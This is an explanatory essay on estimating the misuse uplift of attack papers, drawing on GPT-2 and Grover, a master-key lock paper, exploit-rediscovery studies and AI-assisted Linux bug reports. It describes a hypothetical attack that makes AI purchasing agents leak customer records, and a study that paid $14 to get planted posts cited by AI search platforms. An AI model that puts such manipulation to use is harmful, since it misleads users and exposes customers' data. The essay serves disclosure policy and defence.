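# Estimating how much a single research publication adds to misuse

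## What it means for a paper to add to misuse

An attack paper is a research publication that describes how to make a system fail, leak information or act against its owner's interests. Researchers have published such papers in computer security for decades, and now also write them about artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including chatbots and the software agents built from them. Vendors read these papers to repair their products and other researchers read them to extend the method, but some readers want to carry out the attack. A paper's misuse uplift, or uplift for short, is how much more harm those readers can be expected to do than if the paper had not been published.

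Authors seldom estimate how much a paper adds to misuse. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents that conduct cyberattacks. It found ethics statements in 68% of them, but most of the 54 contained no explicit weighing of the decision to publish. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had already raised the possibility of assessing risk before publication for research on digital security and on inputs that fool AI models.

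### What authors can choose to release

Authors have more options than publishing or staying silent. *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) sorts these options by what authors release, when, and to whom. They can release anything from a bare idea, to papers of varying detail, to source code and a system anyone can run. A redacted attack paper is near the low end of this range because it reports that the attack works, and perhaps how often, but omits the steps. Exploit code, software that carries out an attack on a known flaw, is near the high end.

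What a paper contains affects which attackers it helps. According to Ovadya and Whittlestone, ready-to-run software helps people with minimal technical ability, while detailed information helps people who have some skill but no access to good researchers. The idea alone can also do damage by alerting people who had not realised that a new technique would serve them. Redaction does little to prevent this, since even a heavily cut paper reveals that the attack exists.

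The standard practice for timing publication in software security is coordinated disclosure, which means first telling those who can fix a flaw, then publishing after a fix or an agreed delay. The delay is often 90 days, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). Since September 2021, Chinese regulations have prohibited researchers from publishing details of a flaw before a fix is available.

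Authors can also share the full work with selected people only, but this fails if one recipient passes it on. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that its developer, Stability AI, first offered only as a hosted service. Twelve days later, someone leaked the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which are harder to copy than a text file.

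In practice, authors mix these options. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports flaws in systems that let AI agents buy and pay. The researchers notified three security teams on July 6, 2026 and set a 90-day embargo. During the embargo, they published a preprint without exact code locations or working exploits, which they planned to release when the embargo ended.

### Defining uplift, and choosing a baseline

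Uplift is expected harm with the paper minus expected harm without it, over a stated period and for stated groups of attackers:

U = E[H | paper] − E[H | baseline]

Here H is the harm attackers cause during the period, and E is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The baseline is the alternative to publication used for comparison.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar definition in its "uplift model" for a company about to deploy an AI assistant. The company estimates the risk without the assistant and the risk with the assistant and its safeguards in place, then subtracts the first from the second. The model covers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend. Unlike authors, who cannot recall a published paper, a company can tighten safeguards or restrict access if its estimate proves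 too low.

AI companies also use "uplift" more narrowly, to mean how much a model improves a person's ability to carry out an attack. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company policy that counts only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Under that wording, a published attack paper becomes part of the baseline and lowers the uplift the company would measure for its next model.

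It matters which groups an estimate covers, because publication helps some attackers more than others. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that the main beneficiaries are people who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A paper that greatly helps a small criminal group may give a state intelligence service nothing, and an average over both would hide this difference.

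The estimate depends heavily on the baseline, as an example with invented numbers shows. A researcher finds a flaw in one make of office lock. If she stays silent, burglars who already know the flaw, or work it out, will use it for 40 break-ins over the next year. Publishing a full paper would raise that to 60 if building owners did nothing, but the paper also warns the owners, who replace enough locks to prevent 24 of those break-ins.

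| Course of events | Break-ins if owners do nothing | Break-ins owners prevent | Break-ins that remain | Gross uplift of full paper against this baseline | Net uplift of full paper against this baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full paper now | 60 | 24 | 36 | – | – |
| No paper | 40 | 0 | 40 | 20 | −4 |
| Another team's full paper after six months | 50 | 12 | 38 | 10 | −2 |
| Redacted paper now | 48 | 24 | 24 | 12 | 12 |

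Gross uplift counts only the help to attackers. Net uplift subtracts the harm that publication prevents by helping defenders, again relative to the baseline. Compared with another team's later paper, for example, the full paper leads to 10 extra break-ins by helping burglars and prevents 12 by helping owners, for a net uplift of −2. On these numbers, full publication results in 4 fewer break-ins than silence but 12 more than redaction, so an author who compared it only with silence would publish the full paper and consider the decision safe.

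The last row assumes that a redacted paper prompts owners to act as much as a full one does. It may not, because defenders sometimes need the details as much as attackers do. If the redacted paper prevented only 12 break-ins, 36 would remain, the same number as with the full paper.

Defenders also need a practical fix. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a 2003 case in which a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. No simple and completely effective remedy existed short of giving up master keys, so the paper could prevent little misuse, and its net uplift would have been close to its gross uplift. Software vendors can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it over the internet, so Shevlane and Dafoe judged that disclosure is beneficial more often in software than in AI research.

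Whether authors may use "someone else will publish it" as their baseline is disputed. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude it from the decision and have researchers ask which decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". If every team treats the next team's paper as inevitable, each can call its own contribution negligible while the total grows. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains the same warning about AI models, whose developers could each compare a new release only with the models already available. Such comparisons are still common, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes high-level agreement on judging open release by "marginal risk", the additional risk compared with closed models or existing technology.

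The objection is about what authors ought to do, and it doesn't change the causal estimate. If another team will publish in six months anyway, this paper adds ten break-ins, gross. The field adds twenty by having someone publish at all. An author can defend either figure as long as the baseline is stated with it.

### Four factors and a hypothetical paper

For example, a paper might report a way to make AI purchasing agents from three vendors leak customer records. These agents are programs that use a language model to compare suppliers, place orders and pay. The purchasing-agent paper contains no code, only text. The example doesn't need to specify the attack method, because the estimate depends on facts about attackers and vendors. The harm is the exposure of customers' records and what criminals then do with them.

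Four quantities largely decide how much such a paper adds.

- Prior availability (p) is the share of relevant attackers who already have the technique, or could readily get it, on the day of publication. If p is close to 1, the paper teaches attackers almost nothing, though it may still draw the attention of some who had never looked.
- The rediscovery rate (r) is the rate at which attackers who lack the technique would come to have it without the paper. A high r means that the paper mostly brings forward harm that was coming anyway.
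- The success probability (S) is the chance that an attempt by a given group succeeds once the group knows the technique. Because the purchasing-agent paper includes no code, its readers must build the attack themselves, and S may differ greatly between a novice and a professional criminal.
- The mitigation rate (m) is the rate at which vendors and users fix or protect vulnerable targets. The faster they work, the less time attackers have.

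A fifth number, uptake (u), is the share of attackers lacking the technique who learn it from the paper. A formula can calculate an uplift from these five numbers and an estimate of the damage per successful attack.

Publication can change m by alerting vendors and putting pressure on them, and this effect accounts for much of the difference between gross and net uplift. Private notice might achieve the same effect without informing attackers, but only if someone at the vendor receives it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors, found that 64% had a channel for reporting flaws and 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities. If three vendors were drawn at random from this population, the chance that all three had a channel would be about 26% (0.64 cubed). A channel does not guarantee a fix either. Google's reward program for open-source flaws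 declined reports of the findings in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, and the other two recipients had not responded when the preprint appeared.

### The dispute over GPT-2 and Grover

The best-known public argument about these quantities in AI was over models that write text, in 2019. The developers faced the same choice as researchers with an attack paper, though their work was not an attack paper in the strict sense. In February OpenAI announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters (a measure of model size), but released only a much smaller version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company cited the risk of deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, but said that withholding it would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to discuss the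 consequences. It also wrote that it was "not sure" the decision was right. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) at the University of Washington drew the opposite conclusion in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*. They built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, so that researchers could study the threat. They put the computing cost of training the largest version at $25,000 and the cost of gathering the data at another $10,000, and called the task "easily achievable by real-world adversaries today". They also reported that Grover could tell its own articles from human ones with 92% accuracy, against 73% for the best alternative detector, and argued that keeping such models private would therefore leave defenders without their best tool.

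Two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, then set out to show that withholding the full GPT-2 was futile. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues reported training a replica with about $50,000 of cloud computing and no earlier experience in language modelling. They concluded that "an overwhelming number of interested parties" could do the same. By August OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI. Some researchers told MIT Technology Review that the replications had made the withholding moot.

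The replications are evidence of what was technically possible, but they don't establish how often attackers would have rediscovered the method. The Brown students adapted Grover's published code, reused many of its settings and ran on computing that Google provided, so their result partly reflects how easy earlier openness had made the work. People who can replicate a model may also decide not to release it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) mentions Connor Leahy of the Technical University of Munich, who intended to publish a replica of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking with other researchers. Nobody estimated how many spammers or propagandists wanted such a model, or what share of them would have built one by November.

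OpenAI offered just as little evidence for its side of the counterfactual. Its May update listed the likelihood and timing of replication among the factors in its decision but gave no figure for either. Solaiman and colleagues describe how the company monitored websites and anonymous forums for misuse. They saw some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical understanding, and no sign of anyone carrying it out. They conceded that state-backed groups are much harder to observe. In its November announcement, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That record covers months when the company was withholding the largest model, so it is consistent with either a harmless model or a successful delay. By then OpenAI, too, was writing that motivated actors could replicate language models without any release.

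The claims about defence, which bear on net uplift, had a similar gap, because detection accuracy in a laboratory does not measure how much harm a detector prevents. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company judged that too low for the detector to be used on its own. OpenAI also said that publishing the detector would help adversaries evade it.

The two sides differed less in what they did than in what they said. The Washington team published its code and smaller Grover models but at first gave the largest model only to research teams that applied. More than 30 teams had received it by the time Rowan Zellers defended the release in *Why We Released Grover*, an essay in The Gradient. Vetting applicants makes sense only if some people who want the model cannot easily build it themselves.

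Researchers still combine this argument with caution about what they release. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), which measures how public posts can influence the answers of AI search engines, gives as its first reason for publishing that "the threat is already commercialized". The researchers had better grounds for this than anyone had in 2019, because they had found firms and account markets that already supported this kind of manipulation. That is evidence about p, but it doesn't show what share of would-be manipulators buy from those sellers. The researchers still withheld their content-generation templates because, they said, releasing them would directly lower the barrier to misuse.

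## What attackers could already find

Prior availability (p) is a share of attackers, but authors who call an attack "already public" usually mean only that a description of it exists somewhere. Even then, p can be close to zero, because a description helps only attackers who find it, can work from it and think it worth trying.

### Four senses of "already public"

A technique is already available in the weakest sense if a description of it exists, perhaps in an old forum post or an untranscribed talk. The description is findable if an attacker who wants the result, but doesn't know what the technique is called, would reach it in the time they are willing to spend. It is usable if it is complete enough to work from. (The reader's own skill is counted separately, in the success probability, S.) The description is credible if attackers believe it enough to act on it.

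When a technique exists but lacks one of the other three properties, a paper can add uplift by supplying it. Suppose everything in the hypothetical purchasing-agent paper was already on the web, but in pieces. One vendor's manual explained how its agent reads messages from suppliers, and a customer had complained online about a stranger's details turning up in an order. Neither page alone would give a reader the attack, so a paper that combines them gives attackers something they lacked, even if it contains no new facts.

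A paper can add to misuse by confirming a rumour, even if it omits every step of the attack. Suppose a criminal expects a successful attack to bring in $10,000, and an attempt costs $1,000 in time and accounts. The attempt is worth making only if he puts the chance of success above 10%. Forum gossip that roughly describes the method might leave him at 5%, so he does nothing. A paper reporting that the attack worked in 60% of trials raises his estimate well above 10%, and he already has an outline of the method from the gossip.

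Material can therefore already be available while p is low. Suppose 1,000 criminals want those customer records. Of these, 400 would find the scattered material, 200 of those could work from it, and 50 of those would believe it enough to try, so p is 0.05. If 40% of the other 950 learn the technique from the paper (the uptake, u), publication equips 1,000 × (1 − p) × u = 380 more attackers. Setting p at 1 just because the material exists would put that estimate at zero.

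### The locksmiths and the master key

In 2003, Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher at AT&T Labs, published a paper on an attack against master-key locks. Blaze (2003), in *Keep it secret, stupid!*, says that he read everything he could find about locks, including some of the trade's closed literature, and that the method did not seem to appear there. Schwartz (2003), in the New York Times report *Master Key Copying Revealed*, described the flaw as "little-known" and the attack as "known by some locksmiths". Locksmiths then sent angry letters. Most said both that everyone already knew this and that it was much too dangerous to publish, and a few added that it couldn't possibly work.

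Blaze was too quick to dismiss the letters as self-contradictory. Locksmiths can know a method that most people with an office key do not, so the letter writers could consistently claim that everyone in the trade knew it and that it was too dangerous for the public to learn. Only the few who also said the method couldn't work contradicted themselves.

There is good evidence that the information already existed. Colleagues told Blaze that the paper reminded them of their college days, and several people found internet postings, some of them 15 years old, on how to make master keys. But they searched after reading about the attack, when they knew what to look for, so their success does not show that a stranger would have found the postings in 2002. Len Sassaman, who had worked with locksmithing, wrote on a cryptography mailing list that he had heard of the method in 1997 and was "fairly certain"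 that locksmithing journals had printed it (Sassaman, 2003). He would have to do some digging to prove that, which suggests that an outsider would have had a poor chance of finding it. In the same discussion, Wagner (2003) replied that Blaze deserved full credit for being the first to publish.

The value of p also depends on who counts as a possible attacker. Blaze thought that professional burglars and curious students had long been able to get master keys to the places that interested them, and eWeek's *To Tell or Not to Tell* reported that criminals had known the method for decades. For those groups p may have been high. However, the attack required only a few blank keys, a metal file and access to one lock and its key, so the possible attackers included every tenant, student and employee in a building with master keys. Few of them can have known the method. Nobody counted either group,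 but the second is much larger, so the average p across both would probably have been low.

In his fact sheet, *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability*, Blaze (2003) gave another reason for publishing. He wrote that he had been quietly circulating the details among lock, law enforcement and security specialists since the autumn. By January there was "some evidence" that the details had reached the underground, and he judged that secrecy was no longer possible. If they had, p was higher on publication day than when he made the discovery. It is unclear from the fact sheet whether the underground got them from old folklore or from his circulated draft. If they came from the draft, the right baseline for judging everything he did would be a world in which he had told nobody.

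Shevlane and Dafoe's framework also asks whether the people who could protect themselves would have learned of the problem without the publication. Most building owners would not have. Blaze had heard that the lock industry had known about the problem for over half a century without warning its customers. Even after the paper came out, though, few owners had a cheap way to act on it.

### Buying the attack for $14

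Both sides in the dispute over master keys relied on memory. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* instead drew on searches of Google, Bing, Baidu, GitHub and the marketplace GooFish between January 2025 and March 2026. The searches found 13 firms that sell visibility in AI search, where a chatbot retrieves web pages and writes an answer that cites them. Eight of the firms served the Chinese market. Entry prices for the English-language services ranged from $29 to $2,500 a month.

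The researchers also invented a research topic, checked that it did not appear on ten AI-search platforms and three ordinary search engines, and paid a vendor $14 to promote it. Within 28 minutes of payment, the vendor had put 13 posts on five websites. Within another hour, Doubao, ByteDance's AI platform, was citing one of them and repeating the invented details.

This is much better evidence of availability than a recollection from college. Ordinary search terms turned up the service, and the buyer needed no skill. But buyers had no reason to believe the sellers, whose client counts and results came from their own advertising, and one purchase does not establish a success rate. The researchers went further and tested ten more invented topics, with three posts for each. Nine of the topics appeared in at least one platform's answers within a week. The choice of website also mattered a great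 deal. In five matched comparisons, an article on a site that the platforms often cite always showed up first, while the best result from a seldom-cited site took 20 posts.

A manipulator who doubted the advertisements now has independent figures, so the paper probably makes a service that was already on sale somewhat more credible and easier to use. The researchers respond that their numbers help defenders more, because defenders need them to set priorities, while manipulators can already buy or observe the know-how. This argument is convincing for the basic method but weaker for the measurements, which the vendors had not supplied.

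The decision to withhold the templates used to write the posts is consistent with this. A buyer pays for each job and depends on a vendor who can refuse it or keep records of it. With working templates, a manipulator could do the job without the vendor. The share of manipulators who could get the job done may have been high while the share who could do it themselves was much lower, and releasing the templates would have raised the second share.

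### Ways to measure it

A blind search tests findability directly. The organisers recruit people who have not read the paper and give them the attacker's goal and a time limit, but none of the paper's vocabulary. For the purchasing-agent paper, the instruction might be to spend two days finding a way to get customer records out of such an agent, without carrying out the attack. Someone who has read the paper then judges whether each searcher found the same technique and whether what they found was complete enough to use. To measure credibility, the searchers also state how likely they think the technique is to work.

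Small trials provide less evidence than they seem to. If none of ten searchers finds the technique, p could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 failures in a row. The searchers are also only stand-ins for real attackers. Security graduates search better than novice criminals but lack their contacts, and a blind team in 2002 could easily have missed what a locksmith would have told them in conversation. Insiders are therefore worth asking as well. Cohen (2003), writing on the cryptography mailing list, demanded to know why Blaze had not asked a single locksmith, and Blaze replied that of course he had.

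Monitoring forums and markets reveals some of what outsiders would otherwise miss. An advertisement or a sale sets a lower bound on p, and the price gives some idea of how many attackers could afford the technique. A lack of discussion is harder to interpret, as OpenAI found when it monitored for misuse of GPT-2. A closed channel with a dozen skilled members may matter more than a busy public one.

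Querying AI models is the easiest test, and it needs at least two versions. With web search off, the test measures what a model can produce from its training. With search on, it measures what an attacker could collect by asking, including scattered pieces he would once have had to find and combine himself. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, ten platforms returned 17,211 citations in response to a fixed set of questions, an average of about 14 per question on each platform. That suggests AI search greatly reduces the work of collecting information, although the researchers counted citations and did not time anyone.

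Their results also show how such a test can mislead. A typical pair of platforms shared only about seven of the 20 sites each cited most, so a tester who asks one chatbot sees a fraction of what is reachable. Eight of the ten platforms cited an invented concept within a week of the first posts, but this can make obscure material seem easier to find than it is, because the researchers wrote both the posts and the questions and chose sites that the platforms favoured. In another trial, no platform cited any of 40 posts on a self-hosted blog within a week, and an old thread on a small server could stay just as invisible. Results also depend on when the test is run, since some platforms picked up new posts within a day, others took more than five, and a few went on citing articles after the researchers had deleted them.

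A chatbot's refusal to explain a technique is poor evidence that the technique is hard to find, because an attacker can try another model. A correct answer doesn't necessarily show that an attacker could find the technique either, since it may come mixed with five wrong ones and the attacker may have no way to tell which is right. Someone who doesn't know the technique should judge the answers, because testers who know it will recognise the right one at once. Describing an unpublished attack to a commercial chatbot also discloses it to the company that runs the chatbot.

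### A literature check in the life sciences

Reviewing the published literature is simpler than any of these tests, and a US government assessment relied on it in 2016. The government had paused funding for certain gain-of-function studies, experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger properties, and wanted advice on whether to resume it. It hired Gryphon Scientific, a policy analysis firm, for $1.1 million, according to *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* from the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP. Most of the assessment dealt with accidents, theft and benefits, but one part covered how much harm the information itself could do.

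Casagrande's 2016 slides, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, describe how analysts assessed the information risk for each kind of modification. They asked whether the knowledge would help someone who wanted to cause illness, and whether anyone had already published a method. If someone had published a method, they counted the information risk as "already realized (none remains)". If not, some risk might remain, and they considered how simple the method was. They also judged which actors had the ability and motive to use the information. They concluded that little information risk remained for influenza viruses because the methods were already published. For coronaviruses they found significant remaining risk, though a lack of laboratory models was holding the research back.

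The rule in effect sets p = 1 whenever a method already exists. Casagrande noted in the slides that some of the published methods took specialist skill or covered only part of what a misuser might want, but the headline finding for influenza was still "minimal".

Two critics objected when the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) met that January. According to the minutes (NSABB, 2016), David Relman of Stanford University said that nobody can know every actor's motives, and that new information, or new combinations of information, could still be used for harm. Tom Inglesby of the UPMC Center for Health Security said that new research would bring new information risks. Casagrande granted that many of Relman's scenarios were possible but replied that someone intent on harm would gain little by enhancing strains that already spread easily. This is a better argument than the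 literature check because it applies whether or not the method is in print, but it needs separate support for each kind of research. In slides from February, Casagrande accepted that work on other transmissible pathogens could easily create new information risk.

Critics still complain about how such assessments reach their ratings. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a federal audit, recommended that the US health department publish more about how it assesses risk in this kind of work. An author would learn even less from checking what is in print about attacks on AI systems, because a method described last year may no longer work on the current model.

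### A hundred small additions

Gryphon's rule assigns all the risk to the first paper on a technique and none to later ones. Few authors would state the rule outright, but comparing each paper only with the literature that existed the day before can have the same effect. Suppose a conference accepts any paper expected to add less than one incident a year, and each of a hundred papers adds half an incident. The conference accepts all hundred, and together they add 50 incidents a year.

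The subtraction itself is sound. If each increment is correct, the sum is exactly the effect of the whole series:

U₁ + U₂ + … + U₁₀₀ = E[H | all hundred papers] − E[H | none of them]

When each author rounds a paper's small contribution down to "negligible", the combined contribution of many papers goes uncounted, and the available tests make this hard to avoid. By the usual sample-size formula, showing that a paper had raised p from 30% to 31% would take about 33,000 blind searchers with the paper and as many without it. If 100 honest authors each run a trial with 20 people, none will detect an effect that small.

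How much a paper adds to misuse also depends on the order of publication. If an attack needs three parts and three papers supply one each, the first two add nothing and the last adds everything, though all three were equally necessary. This is one way to read Relman's worry about combinations. Dividing the harm equally among the papers may be a fair way to assign blame, but it would mislead someone deciding whether to publish the third paper, because that decision controls all of the harm.

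An author can fairly reply that she controls only one paper. If she withholds the hundredth, the other ninety-nine stay in print, and she prevents half an incident a year. That is the right number for her own decision, as long as she reports it as a half rather than rounding it down to zero, and someone else tracks the total across all the papers.

Keeping a total requires a fixed starting point, such as the literature on a given date, and a fixed limit. Casagrande made a related argument about laboratory accidents in his February slides. He said that relative increases in risk were hard to interpret without an agreed benchmark, and that the sensible benchmark was the riskiest research anyone should be allowed to do. A fixed limit for publications would stop the total from rising indefinitely. But it would also block whichever author submitted a paper when the total reached the limit, even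 though most of the harm came from other people's work.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the arguments that a paper is "only incremental" and that "someone else will publish it". They recommend judging the family of methods that a paper belongs to, including how later work will develop it. In their example, some critics of OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 said its text was too hard to steer to be useful for disinformation. Within months, that objection was out of date because newer models like Grover let users steer the text by supplying details such as a headline.

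It is hard to decide how large the family of papers should be. Shevlane and Dafoe themselves say that "AI" is too broad, since a lie detector and a robotic soldier raise different problems. If a reviewer draws the boundary too widely, she penalises harmless papers for the risks of others, but if she draws it too tightly, she is again judging one paper at a time. Withholding research also works poorly when only one team does it, because other teams publish anyway and defenders lose what that team would have told them. The benefits to defenders come in small increments too, so counting only the help to attackers would overstate the net harm of the hundred papers.

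## How soon someone else would find it

Attackers who lack a technique on the day a paper is published may soon have found it without the paper. If a criminal would have worked out the purchasing-agent attack himself within a month, the paper gives him at most one extra month with it. If he would never have worked it out, all his use of it is due to the paper. The rediscovery rate (r) describes where attackers fall between these two cases, and authors rely on it whenever they say that someone else would have found the attack anyway.

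### Turning a yearly percentage into a rate

Researchers usually report rediscovery as a percentage, such as the share of software flaws that a second person finds within a year. Converting it to a rate takes one assumption, that an attacker who still lacks the technique is equally likely to find it on any given day. The share who have found it after t years is then

F(t) = 1 − e^(−rt)

and solving for r gives

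r = −ln(1 − F) / t

If 10% find the technique within a year, r is 0.105 a year, close to the percentage itself. The gap grows at higher percentages. If 90% find it within a year, r is 2.3, and the average wait (1/r) is about five months. The formula can also be used to compare rates over different periods. For example, 5% in 90 days is faster than 10% in a year, because it comes to about 19% over a year.

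An attacker who learns the technique from the paper on the day it is published has it for an average of (1 − e^(−rT))/r extra years over the next T years.

Most published figures describe the first other person to find a flaw, whereas r describes attackers in general. Suppose 1,000 criminals each have a 0.01% chance of finding an attack in a year. The chance that at least one of them finds it that year is about 9.5%, but the expected share who find it is only 0.01%. If the first finder keeps it to himself, the other 999 gain nothing, but if he posts it on a forum, most of them may have it within days. Shevlane and Dafoe list sharing among attackers as a separate factor that amplifies independent discovery. An author who uses a yearly rediscovery percentage as r assumes that the first finder tells everyone.

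### Two studies from 2017

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 exploits dating from 2002 to 2016, using data the RAND Corporation obtained from a private group that finds software flaws and writes exploits for them. They checked whether anyone else had since found and disclosed the flaws. For the 127 exploits with usable dates, they fitted a survival model, which can account for flaws still undisclosed when the study ended. The average life expectancy was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. They estimated that a quarter of the exploits would last no more than 1.5 years and another quarter more than 9.5 years.

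Ablon and Bogart also calculated what share of a stockpile its owner would lose to other people's discoveries between yearly checks. The median was 5.76% (approximately 5.7% in their summary). This fits poorly with the average life expectancy of 6.9 years. Their survival model assumes a constant rate, so that life expectancy implies an r of 0.145, or 13.5% a year, more than twice the stockpile figure.

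Part of the difference probably comes from using a median, which is a poor summary of rare events. The median was 0.87% with checks every 90 days. With checks every 30 days it was zero, because most 30-day periods had no rediscoveries, even though checking more often doesn't stop rediscovery. The survival estimate is a better starting point for r because it uses the date of every disclosure and allows for flaws that were still secret when the data ended.

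Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used vendors' records, which may show a duplicate when two people report the same flaw before a fix comes out. They collected 2,679 records from the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic. Nearly all were for flaws of high or critical severity. In 340 of them, or 12.7%, at least one other party had reported the same flaw. These figures come from the October 2017 revision, which corrected the July edition's counting of some repeat reports by the same person or by Google's automated testing system. The correction lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

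The table converts both studies' results to r. The last column uses the purchasing-agent example, in which the paper equipped 380 more criminals, and shows how many extra attacker-years with the technique they would gain in the first year, out of a maximum of 380. The last row is invented for comparison.

| Measurement | Reported result | r per year | Extra attacker-years in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
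| Ablon and Bogart, yearly stockpile check | 5.76% | 0.059 | 369 |
| Ablon and Bogart, life expectancy | 6.9 years | 0.145 | 354 |
| Herr and colleagues, OpenSSL | 2 of 57 (3.5%) | 0.036 | 373 |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 195 of 1,798 (10.8%) | 0.114 | 359 |
| Herr and colleagues, Firefox | 66 of 472 (14.0%) | 0.151 | 353 |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 77 of 352 (21.9%) | 0.247 | 337 |
| Invented case, average wait of one week | – | 52 | 7 |

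Which of the 2017 figures an author uses makes little difference over one year. The gap is wider over five years, with about 1,640 attacker-years at RAND's 5.76% and 1,090 at the Android rate. But only a far higher rate, like the one in the last row, would make the paper's contribution small.

### What the duplicate counts miss

The conversion treats Herr and colleagues' percentages as yearly, as they did. However, they could only count duplicates until the fix became public, because people have little reason to report a flaw after that. For Chrome, 6.9% of flaws had a duplicate within one month, 9.5% within three and about 10% within a year. With a constant r of 0.114, less than 1% would have had a duplicate in the first month.

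One explanation is that some flaws are easy to find, so several people find them at once, and the rest are hard. Another is that repeat finds are no longer counted once a flaw is fixed, an effect that could be large. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how language models find software flaws, reports that Chrome took a median of 50 days to fix reports from outsiders between 2020 and 2023. If each flaw in the 2017 data had also stayed open for 50 days, finding 10.8% of them again in that time would mean an r of 0.83, or 57% a year. That is a rough upper figure, since it assumes that people would have kept finding the remaining flaws at the same pace. The true rate for Chrome could be anywhere between 0.11 and 0.83, a wider range than the difference between the two studies.

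Records can also miss duplicate discoveries. Two teams found Heartbleed, a serious OpenSSL flaw, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credits only one of them. Other duplicates may not be independent, because researchers watch where well-known colleagues are finding flaws and look there too. The duplicate rate also varies with severity. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programs for finding flaws, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1% in the next tier down.

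### Who was looking for the flaws

Herr and colleagues disputed RAND's low figures, but they also pointed out that the two studies addressed different questions. Herr and colleagues counted any two parties who reported the same flaw, whatever their skill. RAND's figures came from a skilled group that kept flaws for use in operations and did not want to report them. Ablon and Bogart suggest that such groups look for different flaws from public researchers and use different methods. Public researchers often rely on fuzzing (feeding a program large amounts of junk input until it crashes), while manual analysis tends to find other flaws.

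RAND's figures cannot settle the dispute over government stockpiles, because that dispute depends on whether a rival state holds the same flaws, and RAND measured how often privately found flaws later became public. If a rival service had found one of them and kept quiet, RAND would have counted that flaw as not found by anyone else.

Herr and colleagues mention one small piece of evidence on how often others find the flaws in a secret stockpile. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. The leak included five serious flaws, and someone else had already used one of them in attacks. That is 20%, but with only five flaws the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 72%, and nobody outside the agency knows how typical the five were.

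The duplicate counts are the closer match for most authors, because academic researchers use much the same tools as the people who report flaws to vendors. Someone who has spent two years on an unusual line of attack may be closer to RAND's private group. Ablon and Bogart note that overlap may be low either because flaws are very hard to find or because they are so plentiful that two searchers seldom find the same one. If they are plentiful, attackers who never find this flaw will probably find another, so publishing it adds less harm than one would expect from a low r.

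### Duplicate reports to the Linux kernel

In 2026 the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, began to describe much faster rediscovery of bugs. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel developer, as saying that the project's private security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and was now getting five to ten a day. Tarreau said that most of the reports were correct, and that the list now received duplicates every day, with two different people reporting the same bug, which he called "something that never happened before".

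On a public security mailing list in April, Clemens Lang of Red Hat wrote that independent groups using large language models (LLMs) were reporting the same issue during the embargo, the period when those who know of a flaw keep it confidential. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the Linux kernel's stable releases, replied in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Greg KH, 2026) that different groups were sending the kernel project the same issue "within just a few days".

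More reports would produce more duplicates even if AI tools searched at random. Suppose the kernel had 5,000 findable flaws and each report described one at random. At 50 reports a week, two reports from the same week would describe the same flaw about once a month. For that to happen daily, there would have to be only about 175 findable flaws. This model is crude because some flaws are easier to find than others, but it suggests that the tools were leading people to the same few places.

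The Linux kernel's rules have changed in response. Its *Security bugs* page already let people report a flaw in public if it was "trivial to discover", for instance with a widely available scanning tool. For other flaws, it allowed a delay of up to seven days once the release of a fix had begun, or 14 in exceptional cases. The common delay is much longer, at 90 days, and the security researcher Himanshu Anand has argued against it. New text, also by Tarreau, extends the exception to flaws found with AI help. According to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*, the text says to treat these flaws as public because they "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day".

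The new text still asks reporters not to post a reproducer (the code or steps that trigger the flaw). Maintainers can ask for it privately. So the kernel developers assume that others can find the flaw, but not that everyone who hears about it can exploit it.

ROI AI (2026), a vendor writing on the same list, says in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that it had sent about a dozen reports to one major project and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. That is too few reports to conclude much from, because even at the 12.7% duplicate rate from 2017, there would be a 20% chance of seeing no duplicates in 12 reports.

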